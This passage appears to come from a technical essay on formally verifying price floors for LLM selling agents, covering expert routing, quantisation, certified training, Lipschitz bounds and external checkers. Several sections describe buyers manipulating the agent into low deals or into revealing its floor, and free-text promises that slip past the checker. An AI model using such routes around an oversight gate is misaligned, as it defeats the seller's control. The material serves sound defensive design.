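### Experts that switch on and off

Mistral Large 4 can leave most of its parameters idle because it is a *mixture of experts*. In the usual design, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small *router* that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. news.at reports that Mistral's model has 128 experts and uses four at each step, plus one that all tokens share.

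Routing makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer chooses between two experts according to a number x between −1 and 1. The first expert outputs a price of 101 + 5x and is used when x is at least 0. The second outputs 103 − 5x and is used when x is negative. As x passes through 0, the price jumps between 103 and 101, but it never goes below 101.

A verifier that can't determine which expert is active must allow for both over the whole range. The first expert's formula then gives prices from 96 to 106 and the second's from 98 to 108, so a price floor of 100 appears to fail. Splitting the query at x = 0 fixes this, because the lowest price is then 101 in one half and above 103 in the other.

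A router resembles a ReLU in this respect. Its scores are usually linear functions of the token's vector, so each selection of experts applies in a region with flat sides, and a finite number of splits settles every choice. The trouble is that there are 10,668,000 ways to choose four experts out of 128, for each token in each layer that has a router.

Most of them would be impossible within a small region, because the leading experts' scores would stay above the rest. If the verifier can prove which four experts are selected, it can leave out the other 124 for that token. But verifying a price floor requires a large region, where the ranges of many scores overlap. If eight experts could fill the four places, each token has 70 possible selections, and ten tokens in a single layer have about 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

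Weighting the experts' outputs adds another product of two varying quantities, bounded by the same loose planes as the products in attention. Rounding is also more dangerous when experts nearly tie, because a tiny difference between two machines could send a token to a different expert and change the output by much more than an ordinary rounding error.

None of the certified text transformers described so far uses routing. BEAVER produced sound bounds for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but it never has to bound the router.

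### Low-precision weights

Operators also compress large models through *quantisation*, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. A signed 4-bit number can take only 16 values, from −8 to 7. To store a weight, the system divides it by a scale factor, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and clamps it to that range. With a scale factor of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which stands for 0.2. A weight of 0.93 would become 9, but clamping reduces it to 7, which stands for 0.7.

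Quantising only the weights hardly changes verification, because the rounded weights are still fixed numbers that the verifier can use in place of the originals. But some systems also quantise the *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These vary with the input, and rounding makes them change in steps instead of smoothly, so the verifier needs separate relaxations for the rounding.

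In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bound how far a quantised network's outputs can stray from the original's. They enclose each neuron's rounding and clamping together in one slanted band, where a simpler method would need two bands and add twice as many directions to the zonotope. They then compute a zonotope for each network and bound the difference between the two networks' outputs.

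This kind of bound would let the seller reuse a proof. If the original agent provably never quotes a price below 103, and quantisation provably changes the price by at most 2, the quantised agent never quotes a price below 101. The seller would have to prove the error bound over the same input set as the price floor.

Debbas and colleagues have so far shown the method working on a much smaller problem, the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. A version with added constraints produced error bounds about 70% to 85% narrower than an earlier method's at the two smallest radii, but the earlier method's bounds were tighter at larger radii. A version without the constraints was nearly 300 times as fast as the earlier method on average. Debbas and colleagues describe existing exact methods for quantised networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

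Several compressed versions of Mistral Large 4 already exist, and each would need its own certificate or error bound. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists a 4-bit file of about 610 gigabytes, 2-bit files of 302 to 378 gigabytes and a 1-bit file of 233 gigabytes. The smallest file averages about 1.8 bits per parameter, so it probably keeps some weights at higher precision. Nobody had published a measurement of how much quality the smaller files lose, let alone a bound on how far their outputs can differ from the original's.

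The original weights change too. Lautier reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the 6 October preview and the release of the weights. In that time its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. A certificate for the preview would have been out of date before the end of the month.

A seller who rents a model may not notice such a change, because the provider can attach an existing name to new weights. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) records that when the company released version 4.1 of its text-recognition model in July, requests for "mistral-ocr-4" began going to the new version.

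## Can the gap be closed or avoided?

A seller who doesn't want to wait for better verifiers can either use a network that developers have trained to be easier to verify, or build the agent so that the price floor doesn't depend on the language model.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks that give the same outputs can differ in how easy they are to verify. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds the pricing rule 105 + 10·ReLU(x + t) − 10·ReLU(x) between 95 and 125. The simpler rule 105 + 10·ReLU(t) gives the same quotes on those inputs, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range, 105 to 115. *Certified training* steers a network towards weights that make its outputs easy to bound. At each step it bounds the worst output in a small region around a training example, then adjusts the weights to improve both that bound and ordinary accuracy.

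Jia and colleagues trained small text classifiers this way in 2019. More recent figures for images come from VNN-COMP 2026, where one of the organisers contributed six convolutional networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art in certified robustness. The organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Labelled correctly | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
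|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training lowers ordinary accuracy even at a radius of 2/255. Increasing the radius to 8/255 lowers it by another 26 percentage points.

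Some of the shortfall in proofs may be due to the verifier. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved score than the narrower one but more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust and correctly labelled, the wide network would score 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks took about 35 days of computing.

None of the six is a transformer. The competition's two vision transformers label about 60% of ordinary images correctly, but that is weak evidence of how much certified training reduces accuracy, because the networks are tiny and their training barely used interval bounds. One model didn't use them, and the other gave them a weight of 0.01.

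Certified training also has to happen before the seller gets the model, so a developer would have to train a language model with bounds in mind, and its customers would have to accept lower performance in return for proofs. The weaker model in Project Deal got lower prices, which suggests that a provable but less capable agent could lose more money through poor bargaining than its price floor saves.

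### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach is to limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. As Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, define it, a function f has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

where the double bars denote a measure of length. The smallest such K is the *Lipschitz constant*. The function 3x + 2 has a constant of 3. The function x² has none over all numbers, because it keeps getting steeper.

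A network with a known bound needs no separate verifier. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that a classifier's label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K).

If the winning label's score leads by 3, the certified radius is 2.1 for K = 1 and 0.0021 for K = 1,000. Computing the scores takes one run of the network, so the certificate takes far less time than bound propagation. Brau and colleagues also point out that such a certificate shows an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

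A Lipschitz bound can prove that a small pricing network never outputs a price below its floor anywhere in the domain. If every input lies between 0 and 1, and changing each input by at most d changes the price by at most 10d, a verifier can divide each input's range into five equal parts and run the network at the centre of each resulting box. Every input in a box is within 0.1 of its value at the centre, so every price in the box is within 1 of the centre's price. If every centre gives at least 101, the price never falls below 100. This takes 3,125 runs for five inputs, but would take about 10⁵³⁷ for the 768 numbers in one GPT-2 embedding.

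The usual way to find K is to multiply the layers' constants, which is quick but overestimates K. For x between 0 and 1, the pricing rule has a true constant of 10, but multiplying its two layers' constants gives 22.9. The overestimate grows with depth. Transformer layers add each part's output to its input, so a part with a constant of 1 can double the bound, and 12 such additions can multiply it by 4,096.

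Attention has a further problem, since the standard version has no global Lipschitz constant at all. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) cites a proof from 2021, and a small example shows the reason. Let a head with query x attend to two tokens, one with key and value a and the other with key and value −a. Its output is

a · tanh(ax),

whose slope at x = 0 is a². The slope is 100 for a = 10 and 10,000 for a = 100. Since a is part of the input too, no single K covers every case. The same review describes an alternative attention layer whose bound doesn't depend on the size of the vectors, though it still depends on the number of tokens.

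Newhouse and colleagues changed the transformer to get around these problems. They removed layer normalisation, divided attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d, and replaced the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average. After every training step, they capped how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

This worked well at a small scale. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy (the share of next tokens predicted correctly) with a bound below 2. Its prediction error was lower than a larger public model's, although Newhouse and colleagues say the public model may not have been carefully tuned. They then trained a transformer with 145 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small, on text from the internet.

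| Cap on the weights | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% |

At ordinary accuracy, the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless, because a certified radius based on it would have more than 250 zeros after the decimal point. The network is probably far less sensitive than the bound implies. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues computed the bound by combining the layers' bounds and suggest that tighter methods exist, but a method would have to reduce the bound by hundreds of orders of magnitude to make it useful.

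Even a bound of 10 wouldn't certify much about a buyer's words. In this model, the root-mean-square size of an embedding is at most 1, so replacing one token can move its embedding by up to 2. The bound allows the scores for the next token to move by up to 20 on the same measure, which is easily enough to change which token scores highest.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) refers to a newer attention layer designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Because the constants of stacked layers multiply, a stack of layers that each have a constant of 1 would keep that bound at any depth. It is still uncertain how well a language model built this way could predict text. The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% is a bad sign, but it comes from one architecture and one training recipe.

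### Proving a large network in pieces

If a network is too large for the verifier's memory, it may help to verify it in parts and chain the proofs, as Ladner and Althoff describe for the blocks of a language model. In this method, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each proof guarantees that one part's outputs lie in the set of inputs that the next proof assumes.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the choice of the set between the parts. Their tool, CoVeNN, works with an existing verifier such as α,β-CROWN. In one example, the first part of a network has two outputs:

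1. The verifier proves that they lie in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. The property of the second part fails on this box.
2. CoVeNN runs the first part on sampled inputs and finds outputs in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. The true range is probably wider.
3. It tries a box in between, [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove that one, but its bounds show how far to widen it.
4. The verifier can prove the widened box, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], and the second part satisfies the property there.

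The samples only suggest which box to try, and the verifier proves the one that CoVeNN ends up using.

On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could handle image classifiers with up to nine blocks of layers; they ran out of memory on larger ones. Duong and colleagues report that CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers in a test with seven networks and 140 properties.

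A box saves memory but doesn't record how its coordinates vary together. If we split the pricing rule after its two ReLUs, with x between 0 and 1, even the tightest box around their values again allows the impossible quote of 95.

A transformer has many such relationships, including those between queries and keys that depend on the same tokens. Splitting the model would reduce memory use, but loose bounds were already a greater problem than memory in the experiments on GPT-2. Assume-guarantee reasoning is more promising where two parts are connected by something simple, such as a single price.

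### Taking the price away from the language model

A price floor doesn't require a language model to choose prices. Consider a seller's agent with four components.

1. The language model reads the buyer's message and fills in a record with the item, the quantity and the buyer's offer per item in whole cents.
2. A pricing program, which could be a small network or a few lines of ordinary code, reads the record and chooses to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer.
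3. The language model writes a polite message to go with that decision.
4. A checker looks up the floor for the item and sends the structured offer or acceptance only if its price is at least the floor.

Suppose a lamp has a floor price of 100 and the buyer offers 95. The pricing program might choose 108, and the language model might write, "That's a bit low for me, but I could do this," with the offer of 108 attached. If a cleverly worded message leads the model to try to accept 95 instead, the checker blocks the acceptance.

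The seller can prove that no structured offer or acceptance below the floor ever leaves the system. The proof concerns only the checker, an ordinary program that compares two whole numbers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the general method, which replaces a neural component in a system's proof with a contract stating what the component assumes and guarantees. Here the contract doesn't have to guarantee anything, because the proof holds whatever the language model outputs.

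This avoids most of the difficulties of certifying the model itself. The proof covers messages of any length, holds for both GPT-2 and Mistral Large 4, and remains valid when the provider changes the weights or compresses them to 4 bits. Using whole cents also avoids rounding problems, at least within the checker.

The pricing network doesn't need a verifier to respect the floor either. Whatever price g(x) it computes, the system can use

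max(100, g(x)) = 100 + ReLU(g(x) − 100),

which is never below 100. A verifier becomes useful when the seller wants more than a floor. For example, the seller might require that a larger order never raises the price per item. That property compares two inputs, so a limit on a single output can't enforce it. VNN-COMP includes queries of a similar form in its NN4Sys benchmark, where some networks must give a larger output for a larger input. Current tools can handle properties of this kind for small networks with few inputs.

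The proof requires every offer to go through the checker. If the agent can also send invoices or email the buyer, it could make the same deal without the checker. The table of price floors must also be correct. If an item's floor were entered as 10.00 instead of 100.00, the item would sell for 10 and the proof would still be valid.

### What gets past the checker

The language model still writes free text that the buyer reads. It might attach a valid offer of 100 to the sentence "I'll send you 20 back once it arrives." The checker would approve this because it checks only the number in the offer. A filter could look for prices in the text, but it would also have to catch "ninety-five", "half of what I asked" and "the same as you paid last time". Nobody has proved that a filter recognises every such promise.

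The seller could close this gap by limiting the agent to fixed sentences with a blank for the price. The wording would then be as safe as the offer, but the agent would lose much of its ability to explain, persuade or answer an unexpected question. The seller could also state in the terms of sale that only structured offers are binding. The checker can't determine whether that term would be legally effective, because that depends on the law and on what the buyer reasonably understood.

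The agent can also accept an offer below the floor if the language model misreads it. A buyer who writes "110 for both lamps" is offering 55 each. If the model records 110 per lamp, the checker lets the agent accept, and the two parties have different deals in mind. The system can reduce this risk by sending back the full record, "two lamps at 110 each, 220 in total", and waiting for the buyer to confirm it. That works only if the buyer, or the buyer's own agent, reads the record correctly.

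If the language model knows that the seller would accept 100, a persistent buyer may get it to reveal this floor and then refuse to pay more. Every sale would satisfy the property, but the seller would earn less than it could have. Keeping the floor only in the checker and pricing program is safer, although buyers could still learn something about it from which offers the agent refuses.

Finally, the other party can't see the checker. This matters to a client who pays a marketplace to run an agent, though not to a seller who runs the system. A cryptographic proof of inference could show that the checker approved a particular offer, and it should take much less computation than a proof about the language model because the checker does so little computing. The proof wouldn't rule out the marketplace making deals without the checker.

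### Gates that come with proofs

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) develops a general version of this design. The language model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and a small program decides whether to allow it. Each type of action has conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The conditions are written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Lean's core program checks whether a proposed sequence of actions satisfies them, and the check fails at the first unsafe step.

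Koomullil distinguishes between proving that an output meets a stated rule and proving that it is right about the world. The framework attempts only the first. For example, it would try to prove that an offer is at least 100, but not that the offer is a fair price for the lamp.

Koomullil tested the gate by having GPT-5 work on file-management tasks in a restricted folder and inserting 18 unsafe actions into its proposals. He had planned to provoke unsafe actions with hostile messages, but in a preliminary check GPT-5 refused to follow more than 95% of such messages. The test therefore measures only the gate's performance, not how often an agent would propose something unsafe.

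| Gate | Unsafe actions blocked, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 |
| Conditions checked in Lean | 12 |

The Lean gate blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions, or 67%, short of the 95% target Koomullil had set before the test. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 89%. The gate blocked none of six legitimate actions that deleted or changed files.

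All six misses satisfied the declared rules. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the gate stopped a sixth deletion. The other miss was an attempt to move a recently changed file, in a task whose rules for moving files didn't cover their age. So the proofs worked as intended, and the failures came from the choice of rules. This is consistent with the paper's claim that no action that broke a declared rule got through. However, the test covered only five tasks, and the paper's author works for a company that promotes the approach.

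A seller could make the same mistake. A minimum price of 100 per lamp still allows the agent to sell a thousand lamps that the seller doesn't have. It also allows the agent to sell a lamp for 100 and include free delivery, which costs the seller 20. Someone has to anticipate each of these cases and write a rule for it, covering stock or the total value of the deal.

Koomullil also proposes attaching a record of the checks to each response, so that a client can see what the system verified and what it assumed. This would help a counterpart who can't inspect the gate. The record's format has been specified but isn't yet part of the compiled software.

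### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of much broader properties than a price floor. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, a requirement they compare with existing standards for critical infrastructure. Their proposal combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They think research could plausibly make such systems competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

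In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly disputes the model of the world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Engineers who build real systems have known about these limits for decades.

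In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that some proposals would require a detailed model of human biology, which he considers wildly beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

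One reply to Dickson accepts most of his specific points but not his pessimism. It says that formal methods are rare today partly because they are difficult, that AI systems will probably become far better at mathematics over the next decade, and that guarantees will become more valuable because society will face more powerful adversaries. The AI-written verifier vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026, which gives this argument some support.

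Cheaper mathematics would help with some of the obstacles more than others, so it is useful to separate the claims.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A verifier can prove that the AI system's outputs meet the specification | Size and structure of the network, if the proof covers the network itself |
| The model of the world is accurate enough for the proof to matter | Modelling the world |
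| Science has no complete set of rules for physical and biological systems | Modelling the world |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough | Modelling the world |
| Systems with guarantees can compete with those without | Both, as well as cost |

Better AI mathematicians could find tighter relaxations or write proofs about checkers much faster. They couldn't overturn Ataei's worst-case hardness theorems for attention, if those are correct, and mathematics alone wouldn't supply missing measurements of the world.

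A floor on structured offers constrains a number that a program outputs. Proving it therefore requires almost no model of the world, and Dickson's objections hardly affect it. The network is the obstacle to proving the floor for the language model itself, and using a checker avoids it.

For broader properties, the order is reversed. To prove that the agent never misleads a buyer, the seller would need a mathematical account of what buyers understand, and a smaller or more verifiable network wouldn't provide one. The refund promised in free text and the offer for "both lamps" are smaller examples of the same problem. The checker compares the numbers correctly in both cases, but a proof would also need a formal definition of what the words commit each party to.
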